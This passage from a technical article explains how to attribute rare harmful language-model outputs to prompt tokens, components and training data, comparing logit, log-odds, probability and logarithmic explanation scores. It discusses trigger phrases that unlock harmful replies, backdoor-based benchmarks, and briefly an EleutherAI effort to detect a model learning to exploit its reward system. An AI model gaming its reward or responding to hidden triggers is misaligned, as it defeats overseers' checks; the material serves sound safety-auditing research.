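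The right alternative depends on the question. Comparing "Sure" with "Sorry" shows what makes the model comply rather than refuse, but comparing "Sure" with "Certainly" explains little more than the wording. A component that added 5 to the logits of both "Sure" and "Certainly" would not change the second comparison, although it would make a rare compliant reply about 148 times more likely. In the table, changing the alternative from "Sorry" to "Perhaps" reverses the order of A and B. The log-odds avoids choosing an alternative by comparing the target with all the other tokens together, with likely tokens counting for more. B's effect on the log-odds is 2.70 rather than 3 because "Perhaps" still competes with "Sure" after B weakens "Sorry".

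Heimersheim and Nanda warn that a logit difference can give false positives. If the alternative starts out very likely, any change that damages the model and makes its predictions more uniform will lower the alternative's logit relative to the target's. The changed component then appears to control the choice between them, when it may only have been necessary for coherent text. They advise also looking at the two logits or log-probabilities separately.

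They don't list this as a problem for the log-probability or the probability, which is reasonable when the target is a likely, correct answer, but it affects both when the target is rare. A model damaged so badly that it chose uniformly among 50,000 tokens would give each one a probability of 20 in a million, which is 20 times the original probability of a one-in-a-million output. Every score in the table would rise, except possibly the raw logit. One way to check for this is to measure a few unrelated rare tokens. If their scores rise as much as the target's, the component probably has no special connection with the behaviour.

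### Log-probability and log-odds

The log-probability and the log-odds are nearly equal for a rare output, so it makes no practical difference which one a researcher uses. Both measure how many times more or less likely the output becomes. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) scores a word in the prompt in this way, as the logarithm of

P(response | full prompt) / P(response | prompt with that token's information removed).

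If the token makes the response a thousand times more likely, the score is 6.9, whether the response started at one in a billion or one in ten thousand. The score can therefore be used to compare causes across prompts with very different starting probabilities. It also suits causes whose effects multiply, because the logarithms of those effects add.

The disadvantage is that a change in these scores doesn't show how much more often the output occurs. A rise from one in a billion to one in a hundred million adds 2.30 to the log-probability, and so does a rise from 1% to 10%. (The log-odds rises by 2.30 and 2.40 respectively.) Over a billion responses, the first rise adds 9 expected occurrences and the second adds 90 million. The average change in log-probability over many prompts can therefore come mostly from prompts on which the behaviour would almost never happen.

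Heimersheim and Nanda raise another difficulty, which is that the log-probability can rise either because the target's logit rose or because its rivals' logits fell. These may involve different mechanisms, and an auditor would want to know whether a prompt made a harmful answer more attractive or weakened the refusal. The log-odds formula separates the two:

change in log-odds = change in the target's logit − change in ln(Σ e^(logit)), summing over the other tokens.

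For A, this gives 3 − 1.98 = 1.02. For B, it gives 0 − (−2.70) = 2.70, so B's whole effect comes from weakening the alternatives. Unlike the total, the split depends on the logits' arbitrary zero, so it is meaningful only after the researcher fixes that zero, for instance by centring the logits.

The log-odds has an advantage when a failure is rare because its trigger is rare. On an input that contains the trigger, the harmful response may be almost certain, and then only the log-odds will still clearly reflect each word's contribution.

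### Probability and suppressing components

Probability is the right unit for risk, because the expected number of harmful responses is the sum of their probabilities. Probabilities also add across different outputs, which logits and log-probabilities do not. *Beyond Patching* (2026) uses this to study how models complete a year with a later one. Many two-digit endings are acceptable, so it sums the probabilities of the acceptable endings and subtracts those of the unacceptable ones. It also reports probability differences for other tasks in which raw logits could mislead, for example because similar tokens take a disproportionate share of the probability. These differences always lie between −1 and 1, which makes prompts easier to compare.

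The difference between two outputs' probabilities is a poor target when one of the outputs is very rare. In the three-token example, component B reduces the probability of "Sorry" from 0.982 to 0.731, with most of the lost probability going to "Perhaps", and raises that of "Sure" by only 0.00001. The probability of "Sure" minus that of "Sorry" rises by about 0.25, but almost all of this comes from the change in "Sorry", so the measurement explains refusal.

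Researchers can now calculate contributions that add up for probabilities as well as logits. *IG-Lens* (2026) divides the change in probability exactly among a model's layers by including the softmax in an integrated-gradients calculation. *TPA* (2025), a method for detecting hallucinations in answers based on retrieved documents, divides the combined contribution of a layer's attention heads to the probability according to each head's effect on the logit. It justifies an approximation in this step on the grounds that hallucinations are often high-confidence predictions. Contributions to the probability are still tiny when the output is rare.

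Targeting the probability can also hide components that suppress the output. Zhang and Nanda (2023) showed this in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, using activation patching in GPT-2 small. They ran the corrupted prompt and restored one attention head's activation from the clean run, the reverse of the version described earlier. Earlier work had identified two "negative name movers" in this model, heads that make the correct name less likely. Zhang and Nanda counted a head as detected if its effect was more than two standard deviations from the average effect.

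Corrupting the prompt by swapping one name for another left the correct name with an average probability of 0.03, so no head could lower it by more than that. The cut-off for detection was a fall of about 0.027. One of the two heads lowered the probability by 0.022 and so went undetected, but the logit difference revealed both. Replacing all the names with unrelated ones reduced the original name's probability to 0.0005. The probability then revealed neither head, while the logit difference again revealed both. When the corruption was random noise, the starting probability was 0.13 and either measure revealed both heads.

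The second test, with a starting probability of one in 2,000, is closest to the problem of rare outputs, although its target was a harmless name that the model was likely to produce on the clean prompt. For a one-in-a-million output, the largest possible fall in probability would be 500 times smaller.

However, this floor does not limit the rise in probability when a researcher removes a suppressing component. Adding C to the three-token model lowers the probability of "Sure" by 0.8 in a million. If the model already included C, removing it from the same starting probability would raise the probability by about 120 in a million, although the log-odds would change by 5 in both cases. A researcher can therefore find out what keeps an output rare by removing components and looking for rises in its probability.

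Removing a component may understate its importance if others compensate for it. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an experiment in which backup components compensated for about 70% of the lost effect. With that much compensation, removing C would raise the log-odds by only 1.5, and the probability of "Sure" would rise from 0.8 to 3.7 in a million.

Part of a prompt can also get a positive score for an output that it partly suppresses. In the name-completion task, the second mention of a name helps the model avoid repeating that name. Chen and colleagues found that in GPT-2 small this mention still got positive credit for predicting the name, equal to 7.3% of the prompt's total positive credit, because the model also tends to copy names it has seen. They could identify the suppression only by comparing this share with the 23.9% in control prompts where no name was repeated. A harmful request could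 also have both effects, since it names the forbidden topic and triggers the refusal, and its overall score would not show how large either effect was.

### How much the choice changes real explanations

Nguyen measured how much an explanation changes when only the target score changes. The experiment applied integrated gradients to OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model, as it answered 120 factual questions. Each explanation ranked the prompt's tokens by their importance for a token in the answer. The rank correlation in the table is 1 if two scores give the same order and about 0 if the orders are unrelated.

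| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Overlap between the top five tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Logit and log-probability | 0.57 | 60% |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 | 54% |
| Log-probability and probability | 0.47 | 43% |

The rankings in the last row can differ because integrated gradients averages over a path instead of using a single input. Numerical error probably also contributed. OLMoE sends each token through a few of its many "expert" blocks, and the selected experts can change abruptly along the path. In a related test on 60 of the questions, the attributions should have added up to the change in the logit, but their sum was off by a median of 47%, even with 200 steps. The correlations therefore show that rankings depended heavily on the score in this set-up, but not how much they would differ if the calculations were exact.

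Nguyen proposes that every attribution should come with a "contract" that specifies five things:

- the score
- what the calculation holds fixed
- the output it explains
- the process that generated the output
- which features can receive credit

Whether the model's own earlier words could receive credit mattered about as much as the choice of score. When they could, they got 29% of the credit, compared with 25% for the question. Holding them fixed, so that only the prompt could receive credit, changed the ranking of the prompt's tokens, with a rank correlation of 0.63 between the old and new orders. Nguyen warns against the "self-attribution fallacy", which is concluding that the prompt did not matter because most of the credit went to the model's own words. This mistake would be easy to make with a harmful response, since its opening words may make the rest quite likely.

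Zhang and Nanda also found that the choice of score could change where an effect appeared. They used 145 pairs of prompts about facts, such as "The Eiffel Tower is in", and restored groups of five neighbouring neuron layers in the larger model GPT-2 XL. When they corrupted the prompts with random noise and measured probability, the total effect was larger at the last token of the subject, at 1.74 times the effect at its middle tokens. When they measured the logit difference instead, the effect at the last token was smaller, at 0.77 times the effect at the middle tokens.

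Neither experiment shows which score gives the more correct explanation, because nobody knows the true importance of each token. Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024) avoided this problem in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods* by training image classifiers to give a chosen answer whenever a picture contained a particular pattern, so a good explanation of that answer should point to the pattern. They tested nine attribution methods on three sets of images. Methods that average gradients along a path generally did better when explaining logits, while methods that build a map from a late layer's activations did better with probabilities. Results for simpler gradient methods were mixed. The difference in results between logits and probabilities narrowed as the number of possible classes increased.

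*Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) found the opposite for its own path-averaging method. Switching from probability to logit made the results worse in all nine combinations of dataset and image classifier, but the same attribution method still came out best. The paper used a different test, which measured the effects of removing and restoring pixels, so the two results do not conflict directly. Together, though, they make it hard to recommend either logits or probabilities for every method and test.

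These results also provide little evidence about rare outputs. Nguyen's model always chose its most likely next token, and Yang and colleagues explained an answer that the pattern had made likely. Their setup is a fair model for auditors who have already found a trigger, but not for auditors trying to explain a response that remains improbable on every input.

### Log-odds in training-data attribution

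The choice of score also matters when researchers trace an output to examples in the training data. Many tracing methods estimate how the model's loss on a test question would change if a training document had been weighted slightly more heavily in training. They compare the gradient of the loss on the question with its gradient on the document, often after correcting for curvature. The loss is usually cross-entropy, which is the negative log-probability of the correct token.

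Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, compared cross-entropy with the negative log-odds. For a single token with probability p, the cross-entropy gradient is the gradient of the negative log-odds multiplied by 1−p. A document's gradient combines those of all its tokens, so cross-entropy gives little weight to tokens that the model already predicts confidently. A token with a probability of 0.99 gets one ninetieth of the weight of a token with a probability of 0.1. The words that state a fact may therefore contribute very little to the document's gradient if the model has learned the fact thoroughly.

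Yu and colleagues tested this by teaching invented facts to the 4-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-4B, so that they knew which documents had taught each fact. One set of documents described functions that always return the same value, and another gave rules for sorting objects into queues. They then asked the model about each fact in new wording and had each method rank the training documents. If 50 documents taught a fact, they counted how many of those ranked in the top 50, a measure called recall.

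In one test, researchers added thousands of misleading documents that copied the wording of the questions. The simplest method, which multiplies the two gradients, had a recall of 1% with cross-entropy and 35% with log-odds. Keeping only the ten highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall with cross-entropy to 30%. Combining log-odds with the ten-token limit gave 100%. Across six methods and all the tests, the combination raised average recall by 35 to 72 percentage points.

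Yu and colleagues also used an existing benchmark of real facts. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest, retrained the model and measured how much its accuracy fell. A larger fall means that the method found more of the documents that mattered. For a method called TRAK, using log-odds increased the fall from 8% to 40%. TRAK already calculated log-odds gradients but then multiplied the scores by an average of 1−p to match cross-entropy, and Yu and colleagues left out this last step. For two other methods, log-odds and the ten-token limit together increased the fall from 7% to 23% and from 30% to 46%. The retraining test is strong evidence because it directly measures the effect of removing the documents. But on the invented facts, ordinary keyword search also did well, since the questions and the relevant documents shared unusual words.

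The gains come from confident tokens in the training documents. Switching scores for a rare output would not produce them, because the log-odds and log-probability of a rare output have nearly identical gradients. Yu and colleagues used log-odds for the test question throughout and changed only the score for the documents.

Their result may still help explain why an output is rare. Suppose safety training included thousands of refusals, and the model now predicts their wording with near certainty. Cross-entropy would give those examples very small gradients, so a list of the documents that suppressed the harmful answer might omit them. Using log-odds instead would restore their weight. Yu and colleagues studied single-token answers to factual questions, so this use remains untested.

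### Matching the score to the question

A researcher should choose the score according to what the explanation is for:

| Question | Score to use |
|---|---|
| How many more harmful responses does this cause produce? | Probability, averaged over realistic inputs |
| What makes this output more or less likely? | Log-odds, or log-probability if the output stays rare |
| Why did the model produce this output and not that one? | Logit difference between the two, with each logit checked separately |
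| What did each component add directly? | Logit difference, or centred logit if there is no natural alternative |
| What keeps this output rare? | Rise in log-odds when a component is removed |
| Which training documents taught the model this? | Log-odds for each token in the documents |

For a given input, reporting the starting probability and the change in log-odds answers the first two questions, because multiplying the old odds by e^(change) gives the new odds. A rise of 2.7 in log-odds takes an output from one in a million to 15 in a million, or from 10% to 62%.

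## How should credit be shared when several unlikely conditions must coincide?

A rare output may need several things to happen at once, such as an odd phrase in the prompt and an unlucky first word in the reply. In *Formalizing and Falsifying Causal Pathways of Rare Events*, Haghighat and Janzing (2026) consider an AND gate with two independent inputs, which switches on only if both inputs are on. The inputs are on with probabilities of 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻¹, so the gate switches on with a probability of 10⁻¹⁰. Both inputs are necessary, but the rarer one seems to explain more, much as a spark explains a fire better than the oxygen in the room does.

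How much more it explains depends on the method of scoring:

| Score | Rare input | Common input | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in mean | 0.1 | almost 0 | If this input is on, how far does the event's probability rise towards 1? |
| Shapley value | 0.55 | 0.45 | How much of the rise does this input add, averaged over every order of switching on the inputs? |
| Logarithmic explanation score | 0.9 | 0.1 | How much of the event's improbability, counted in factors of ten, does this input remove? |

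Switching on the rare input raises the event's probability, which is also the mean of its 0-or-1 outcome, from almost zero to 0.1. The Shapley value, which game theory uses to divide a team's winnings among the players, averages what each condition adds over the possible orders of switching them on. The rare input adds 0.1 if it is switched on first and almost 1 if it is second, which averages to about 0.55. On the logarithmic scale, the rare input takes the probability from 10⁻¹⁰ to 10⁻¹, which covers nine of the ten factors of ten between the starting probability and certainty.

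The figure of 0.55 comes from measuring in probabilities, not from Shapley's averaging. Budhathoki, Minorics and colleagues (2022), in *Causal structure-based root cause analysis of outliers*, applied Shapley values to log-probabilities instead. In an AND gate with independent inputs, an input of probability p then contributes −log p regardless of the order in which inputs are added, so the rare input again gets nine tenths of the credit.

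Haghighat and Janzing also object that the ordinary Shapley value depends on how finely a researcher divides the other causes. Suppose the common input consists of two independent conditions, each with a probability of 0.316. The event is as likely as before, but the rare input's Shapley value falls from 0.55 to about 0.47, while its logarithmic score stays at 0.9.

### The explanation score

Oesterle, Mastakouri and colleagues (2023) introduced the logarithmic score in *Beyond Single-Feature Importance with ICECREAM*, which looks for the causes of cloud-computing failures and of machine-learning decisions. The definition is

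explanation score = 1 − log P(event | do(causes)) / log P(event).

"do(causes)" means setting the causes to their observed values and letting everything else vary as usual. A score of 1 means that the causes guarantee the event, 0 means that they make no difference, and a negative score means that they make it less likely. The score is the change in log-probability divided by the largest possible increase, so it rescales the previous section's log-probability scores to have a maximum of 1.

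Oesterle and colleagues chose a score that is not additive across causes. Suppose a cloud service fails only if two components fail together. If both are working, either one is enough to explain why the service is up, so each scores 1, and the pair also scores 1. In a version published in 2025, they also require that a cause's score not depend on how the other causes are grouped, a requirement that the ordinary Shapley value failed above.

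A cause can receive a very different score when an auditor sets it than when they only observe it. In an example adapted from Haghighat and Janzing, phrases A and B each appear in about half of all prompts, but together in only one prompt in two million. The model gives a harmful response whenever both are present. Only one in a million prompts containing A also contains B, so an auditor who only observed A would give it a score of 0.05. Inserting A into randomly chosen prompts would produce the harmful response about half the time, giving A a score of 0.95.

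This example also qualifies the rule Budhathoki and colleagues draw from their AND gate, that only rare events can explain a rare event. Neither phrase here is rare, though their combination is. Observing a condition of probability q can multiply another event's probability by at most 1/q, so observing A can at most double it, but inserting A multiplies it by a million.

Because the score applies to groups, Oesterle and colleagues use it to find the smallest group of causes that explains an outcome almost completely. They test single causes first, then pairs, and so on. In a simulated cloud application with ten services, this search found the responsible failures almost every time, even when more than two had combined, whereas rival methods became much less accurate. However, the researchers knew the application's causal structure in advance, and it had only ten services, whereas a 50-word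 prompt has 1,225 pairs of words and 230,300 groups of four. The search may also find no group that scores near 1, because a response can remain improbable on every prompt and depend on luck in sampling.

### Chains of rare events

Haghighat and Janzing extend the score to "causal pathways", the events that connect a root cause to its final effect. One of their examples is a chain of four events in which each can happen only if the previous one has. They don't specify what the events are, so the descriptions below are only an illustration.

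| Event | Probability given the previous event | Overall probability | Share of credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user raises an obscure topic | 10⁻³ | 10⁻³ | 3/8 |
| A search tool fetches a certain document | 1 | 10⁻³ | 0 |
| The reply begins to comply | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ | 3/8 |
| The reply gives full instructions | 10⁻² | 10⁻⁸ | 2/8 |

The probability of the whole chain is the product of the second column, so its logarithm is a sum with one term for each event. Dividing each term by the total gives shares that add up to 1 and do not depend on any order, so Shapley averaging is unnecessary. The second event is as rare overall as the first, but it gets no credit because it followed automatically. Naming the first and third events as root causes gives a score of 3/4, and adding the fourth raises it to 1. Choosing between these explanations means trading simplicity against completeness. Ebtekar,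 Wang and Janzing (2025) proved a more general result in *Toward Universal Laws of Outlier Propagation*, which divides the unexpectedness of a joint observation among the mechanisms that produced it.

The shares add up because they explain why all the events happened together, and this can differ from explaining the last one. Suppose a cause with a probability of 10⁻¹⁵ always produces an intermediate event, which lowers the probability of the target from 10⁻³ to 10⁻⁵. The three events occur together with a probability of 10⁻²⁰, and the cause gets 3/4 of the credit for that coincidence, although it made the target a hundred times less likely. Haghighat and Janzing therefore define a stricter measure:

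pathway score = 1 − log P(all events on the pathway | do(root causes)) / log P(target).

In this case the pathway score is −2/3, so the explanation fails. In the four-event chain, the target cannot occur without the other events, so the two measures agree.

A pathway can also be weak even when every link in it is strong. Suppose a phrase appears in one prompt in 10¹². When it appears, it has a one-in-a-thousand chance of activating an internal feature that nothing else activates, and this feature always produces a harmful response. The phrase raises the feature's probability from 10⁻¹⁵ to 10⁻³, for a score of 0.8. The feature's own score for the response is 1. But if the response also occurs once in a thousand replies for unrelated reasons, the phrase only doubles its probability, from 0.001 to 0.002. The phrase's score for the response is then only 0.1, and the pathway score is practically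 zero. The first link's score is high because it is relative to the feature's rarity, but the response is far more common than the feature. A researcher who checked a circuit one connection at a time could therefore mistake a weak pathway for a strong one.

Haghighat and Janzing also tried the pathway score on an explanation written by a language model. They asked Claude Opus 4.5 for a chain of events that left an imaginary American homeless, then asked it in separate conversations how probable each step was. The score was only 0.29, mainly because the model gave eviction a 5% chance of leading to family estrangement. They chose the example because it was instructive and did not check the model's estimates. They warn that even a high score cannot show that the assumed causal structure is true.

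### Necessity and sufficiency

The probability of necessity is the chance that an event would not have happened without a cause, in a case where both occurred. The probability of sufficiency is the chance that adding the cause would have produced the event, in a case where neither occurred. The explanation score seems closer to sufficiency, since it measures how likely the event becomes once the cause is present. Haghighat and Janzing show that for rare events it guarantees more about necessity. If the cause never makes the event less likely and the two share no hidden cause, then

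probability of necessity ≥ 1 − P(event)^score = 1 − P(event) / P(event | cause).

A cause that makes an event 100 times as likely as usual is necessary in at least 99% of the cases where both occur. Any other route to the event would also have to be improbable, so it is unlikely to have been available in the same case. For an event with a probability of 10⁻⁸, a 100-fold increase corresponds to a score of only 0.25.

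A cause that raises an event's probability from 10⁻¹² to 10⁻² has a score of 5/6 and is almost certainly necessary, but its probability of sufficiency is only about 1%. An auditor who found a phrase with this effect in a prompt that had led to a harmful response could conclude that the response would probably not have occurred without it. But inserting the phrase into a new prompt would fail to reproduce the response about 99 times out of 100, so a few failed attempts would not rule it out as a cause.

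The bound describes the general case and may not hold for a particular prompt. If a prompt contains two phrases that each guarantee the response, removing only one doesn't change the response's probability.

### Two phrases in one prompt

The following invented numbers show how credit is shared when two phrases reinforce each other. Both phrases are so rare in ordinary prompts that leaving one to chance is practically the same as leaving it out.

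| Phrases in the prompt | Probability of the response | Explanation score |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 10⁻⁸ | 0 |
| A only | 10⁻⁵ | 0.375 |
| B only | 10⁻⁶ | 0.25 |
| Both | 10⁻² | 0.75 |

Phrase A alone makes the response 1,000 times more likely than its baseline probability of 10⁻⁸, and phrase B alone makes it 100 times more likely. If these effects simply multiplied, the probability with both phrases would be 10⁻³. The actual probability is 10⁻², and the extra factor of ten is the interaction between the phrases. On a log scale, the interaction accounts for one of the six factors of ten between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻². On a plain probability scale, no interaction would mean that the two separate rises add, giving about 0.000011, so the interaction accounts for 99.9% of the rise to 0.01. A claim that two phrases interact strongly therefore means little unless the researcher also gives the scale.

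The order of the phrases matters too:

| Phrase | Effect of adding it to a prompt with neither | Effect of removing it from a prompt with both |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 times more likely | 10,000 times less likely |
| B | 100 times more likely | 1,000 times less likely |

Adding a phrase to an ordinary prompt shows its effect there, which helps an auditor decide whether the phrase is worrying by itself. Removing it from this prompt shows whether its absence would have prevented the response, which helps in choosing what to filter. Removing A eliminates 99.99% of the risk and removing B eliminates 99.9%, so these percentages are not shares of a total. Even with both phrases present, the response appears only 1% of the time. The missing quarter of the explanation score comes from the rest of the prompt and chance in sampling.

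Janzing, Budhathoki and colleagues (2019), in *Causal structure based root cause analysis of outliers*, had already noted that removing causes one at a time gives credit that depends on the order, and used Shapley values to average over the orders. Applied to the log probability here, the Shapley value would give A 3.5 of the six factors of ten and B 2.5. Applied to the probability itself, it would divide the credit almost equally. Neither division would show that the phrases work better together. König, Günther and von Luxburg (2025), in *Disentangling Interactions and Dependencies in Feature Attributions*, similarly criticise common importance scores for mixing a feature's own contribution with the effects of combining it with others. With only two phrases, it's better to report the probability for each of the four combinations. Ten phrases would have 1,024, so some summary would be unavoidable.

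### Scoring prompt tokens with a log-ratio

*Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, whose log-ratio score appeared in the previous section, asks the removal question for each token in a prompt. Deleting a token could leave an ungrammatical prompt, so the method averages over what might have stood in its place:

1. Put every token in the vocabulary in that position in turn, including the original, and calculate the probability of the original response each time.
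2. Weight each result by how likely that token is, given the rest of the prompt. A language model predicts only forwards, so the method multiplies the token's probability after the preceding words by the probability of the remaining words after it, then rescales the weights to sum to 1.
3. Divide the response's probability under the real prompt by the weighted average, and take the logarithm.

A negative score means the likely alternatives would, on average, have made the response more probable. In the two-phrase example, if each phrase were a single, hard-to-guess token whose usual replacements had no effect, A would score about 9.2 (ln 10,000) and B about 6.9 (ln 1,000).

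A token's score is limited because the average includes the original token. If the original token's weight is w, the average is at least w times the response's probability under the real prompt, so the score cannot exceed −ln w. A token that the rest of the prompt makes 90% likely can therefore score at most 0.105, however much the response depends on it. This limit is a problem for trigger phrases of several tokens, since each token may be easy to guess from the others. It may also help explain why, in the paper, the label "Passage", which the models split into two tokens, scored lower than "Question", which they kept whole. Replacing the whole phrase at once would avoid the problem but add many more combinations.

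The tests covered seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters. On six of the models, the paper compared the log-ratio with five other methods, including gradients and word deletion, using four measures of how well the scores matched the model's behaviour. The log-ratio did better than the others or about as well in most cases. In one anecdote that is harder to interpret, a small Llama model gave a garbled answer to a question about a space probe, and the second half of "Passage" had a negative score. A negative score suggests that replacements would make the garbled answer more likely, but changing the word to "Sentence" produced a coherent answer.

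The tests provide little evidence about rare outputs, because each response was either the one the model produced by always taking its most likely token or the most frequent of 500 samples. The method also requires a lot of computation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, a 30-token prompt requires scoring 1.5 million versions. The paper suggests trying only the most likely replacements, but this would be riskier for a rare response. A replacement with a weight of one in 10,000 that gave the response a probability of 1% would add 10⁻⁶ to the average, which could be more than all the other replacements combined.

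### Where logarithmic credit can mislead

The explanation score depends on the reference distribution, meaning the inputs and sampling settings that determine the event's usual probability. Suppose a harmful response has a probability of 10⁻⁸ across all prompts but 10⁻⁴ across chemistry questions. A phrase that raises the probability to 10⁻² scores 0.75 against the first baseline and 0.5 against the second. The choice of baseline can also reverse the ranking of causes. A spark usually explains a fire better than oxygen does, but in a laboratory that excludes oxygen and is full of sparks, oxygen would be the better explanation. Both baselines are valid, but scores from different baselines are not comparable.

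The score also requires estimates of very small probabilities. Moderate errors have a limited effect. If the true baseline in the two-phrase example were 10⁻⁷, the score for both phrases would fall from 0.75 to 0.71. But an auditor who ran 10,000 ordinary prompts would probably see no harmful responses and so estimate the baseline as zero, which has no logarithm. Using the 95% upper bound of 3 in 10,000 as the baseline would give phrase A a score of −0.42, although the phrase makes the response 1,000 times more likely. For a behaviour with many possible wordings, getting a usable estimate usually requires the rare-event methods described later.

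As with the log-probability, a cause can get substantial credit even when the event remains extremely unlikely. Raising a probability from 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁻¹⁰ earns a score of 0.5, the same as raising it from 1% to 10%.

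## How can a whole behaviour be explained, and not one token?

Suppose an auditor samples a model until it gives instructions for making a weapon, then traces one sentence of the reply back to words in the prompt. That explains the sentence, but the model could have worded the same instructions in many other ways. If the reply were a numbered list, the auditor would credit a component that favours numbered lists, even if the model would have written equally harmful paragraphs without it. To explain the model's tendency to give such instructions, the auditor needs to know what changes the total probability of all the harmful responses, a sum with far too many terms to calculate.

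### An average over examples

For a given prompt, let p(y) be the probability of a response y, and let P be the probability of the behaviour, which is the sum of p(y) over every response that shows it. If a researcher slightly adjusts something inside the model, such as a weight or the strength of an attention head, P can change. The researcher can find the slope of P with respect to that adjustment without calculating P itself.

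1. The slope of ln P is the slope of P divided by P, so it is the sum of the slopes of p(y), divided by P.
2. The slope of each p(y) is p(y) times the slope of ln p(y).
3. The slope of ln P is therefore the sum of p(y)/P times the slope of ln p(y).

Since p(y)/P is the share of y among the responses that show the behaviour, this gives

slope of ln P = average slope of ln p(y), over responses that show the behaviour,

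where each response counts in proportion to how often the model produces it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves this identity for use in training, where the "behaviour" is a correct answer. Its right-hand side contains only the log-probabilities of complete texts, which software can calculate for any given text, however improbable. A researcher can therefore explain one response at a time and average the results.

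A component's average effect across a behaviour's responses can differ greatly from its effect on any one response. Suppose 90% of a model's harmful responses present the instructions as fiction and 10% give them bluntly. As a component is strengthened, the log-probability of a blunt response changes with a slope of 5 and that of a fictional response with a slope of −0.2. The slope for the whole behaviour is the weighted average, 0.1 × 5 − 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.32. An auditor who explained only a blunt response would overstate the component's effect by a factor of about 16, and one who explained only a fictional response would get the direction wrong.

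The same argument works for the rate over many prompts, provided that the adjustment applies to all of them. The average then runs over pairs of prompts and responses in which the behaviour occurs. A similar identity covers changes of a finite size, such as deleting a word from the prompt:

P after ÷ P before = average of (p(y) after ÷ p(y) before), over responses that show the behaviour before the change.

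This version is better at finding what the behaviour depends on than what suppresses it. Deleting a word might make the behaviour far more common, but in wordings that were almost absent before, and a modest sample of responses to the original prompt would contain none of them.

### Why ordinary samples are not enough

An auditor who draws N responses can average the slopes for those that show the behaviour, but has to record zero if none do. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* shows that the expected result is the true slope multiplied by the chance of seeing at least one example, 1 − (1−P)ᴺ, where P is the probability of the behaviour. For a one-in-a-million behaviour and 1,000 responses, this factor is about 0.001, so the expected explanation again shrinks towards zero, this time because of the sampling and not because any function is flat. About 999 in 1,000 such audits would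 show no effect, and the remaining one would probably explain only a single wording of the behaviour.

Using the same number of samples for every prompt can also distort an average over prompts. *SERA* (2026) studies a common version of the estimate where the factor is 1 − (1−P)ᴺ⁻¹. With 64 responses per prompt, a prompt that produces the behaviour 10% of the time keeps 99.9% of its slope, but one that produces it 0.01% of the time keeps only 0.6%. *SERA* corrects for this by taking more samples from prompts that produce the behaviour less often.

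Harmless responses do contain the same information in principle. Probabilities sum to 1, so anything that makes harmful responses more likely must make the others less likely. But the average slope over the harmless responses is about a million times smaller than the one the auditor wants, and random variation hides it. Detecting it would take roughly 1/P² responses, or a trillion, whereas finding one harmful example takes about a million. For practical purposes, no method that works from samples alone can explain a behaviour without examples of it. (A behaviour that consists of a single token is an exception, because the model's logits give its probability directly.)

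Auditors often get examples from an altered model, such as a copy trained to comply. These examples need reweighting because the altered model may produce some wordings more or less often than the original does. If p(y) and q(y) are the probabilities of a response under the original and altered models, the response's weight is p(y)/q(y), rescaled so that the weights of the harmful examples average 1. Suppose 80% of the altered model's harmful responses are blunt and 20% are fictional. Without reweighting, the component from the earlier example would get a slope of 3.96. Giving each blunt response a weight of 0.125 and each fictional one a weight of 4.5 restores the correct slope of 0.32.

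Reweighting can't supply a kind of response that is missing from the sample. EleutherAI, a research group, tried to detect early signs that a model in training was learning to exploit flaws in its reward system. It trained a copy of the model on such exploits, used the copy's reasoning as opening text for the original, and reweighted the results by importance sampling. Early in training, this method underestimated the rate of exploits by orders of magnitude.

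### Where a response turns

Researchers can also use typical examples to study when the behaviour became likely. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) defines the prefix value as the probability that a response will show the behaviour, given the text so far. This value starts at the behaviour's probability for the prompt and is 1 at the end of a response that shows the behaviour.

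Dividing each prefix value by the one before gives a series of ratios. When they are multiplied together, every intermediate value cancels:

(V₁/V₀) × (V₂/V₁) × … × (1/Vₙ₋₁) = 1/V₀.

When the prompt is fixed, V₀ is the rate, so the product of the ratios is 1/rate. In the invented response below, the starting probability is one in a million.

| Text so far | Prefix value | Ratio to previous value | Share of the six factors of ten | New endings needed for 10% error |
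|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10⁻⁶ | – | – | 100 million |
| Opens without an apology | 10⁻⁵ | 10 | 17% | 10 million |
| Suggests treating the request as fiction | 10⁻² | 1,000 | 50% | 10,000 |
| Starts a list of materials | 0.5 | 50 | 28% | 100 |
| Gives full instructions | 1 | 2 | 5% | 0 |

The suggestion of fiction accounts for half of the improbability, even though the response is still 99% likely to end harmlessly after it. On a plain probability scale, the last two steps would account for 99%. If a sentence makes the behaviour less likely, its ratio is below 1, and the other ratios must make up for it.

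The calculation can start before the prompt is chosen. V₀ is then the overall rate of the behaviour, and the first ratio is the factor by which the choice of prompt raised it. In Model A from the first section, which always misbehaves when the prompt contains a rare trigger, this step accounts for the whole factor of a million. In Model B, which can misbehave on any prompt, the whole factor comes from the response.

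As with the observed phrases in the previous section, text can multiply the prefix value by a thousand only if its chance of appearing was at most one in a thousand. But most low-probability wordings barely change the prefix value.

To estimate a prefix value, a researcher cuts the response where the prefix ends, has the original model write many new endings, and counts how many show the behaviour. The early values are the hardest to estimate because the behaviour is still rare. Measuring every value in the table to within 10% would take about 110 million endings, nearly all for the first two rows.

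With only 100 endings at each point, the first two estimates would almost certainly be zero, and the third would be zero 37% of the time. The results would look like 0, 0, 0.01, 0.5 and 1, so the turning point would seem to be the list of materials, and the thousandfold rise just before it would be missed. Splitting, a method for estimating rates, reduces the amount of sampling needed by copying the partial responses that seem to have higher prefix values.

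Estimates of zero can also be misleading for much more common outcomes. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) estimated the chance that a partly written solution would end correctly, using 4 to 16 new endings at each point. Many estimates were zero, and some of them were followed by success rates above 10% later in the same solution.

### Resampling a model's reasoning

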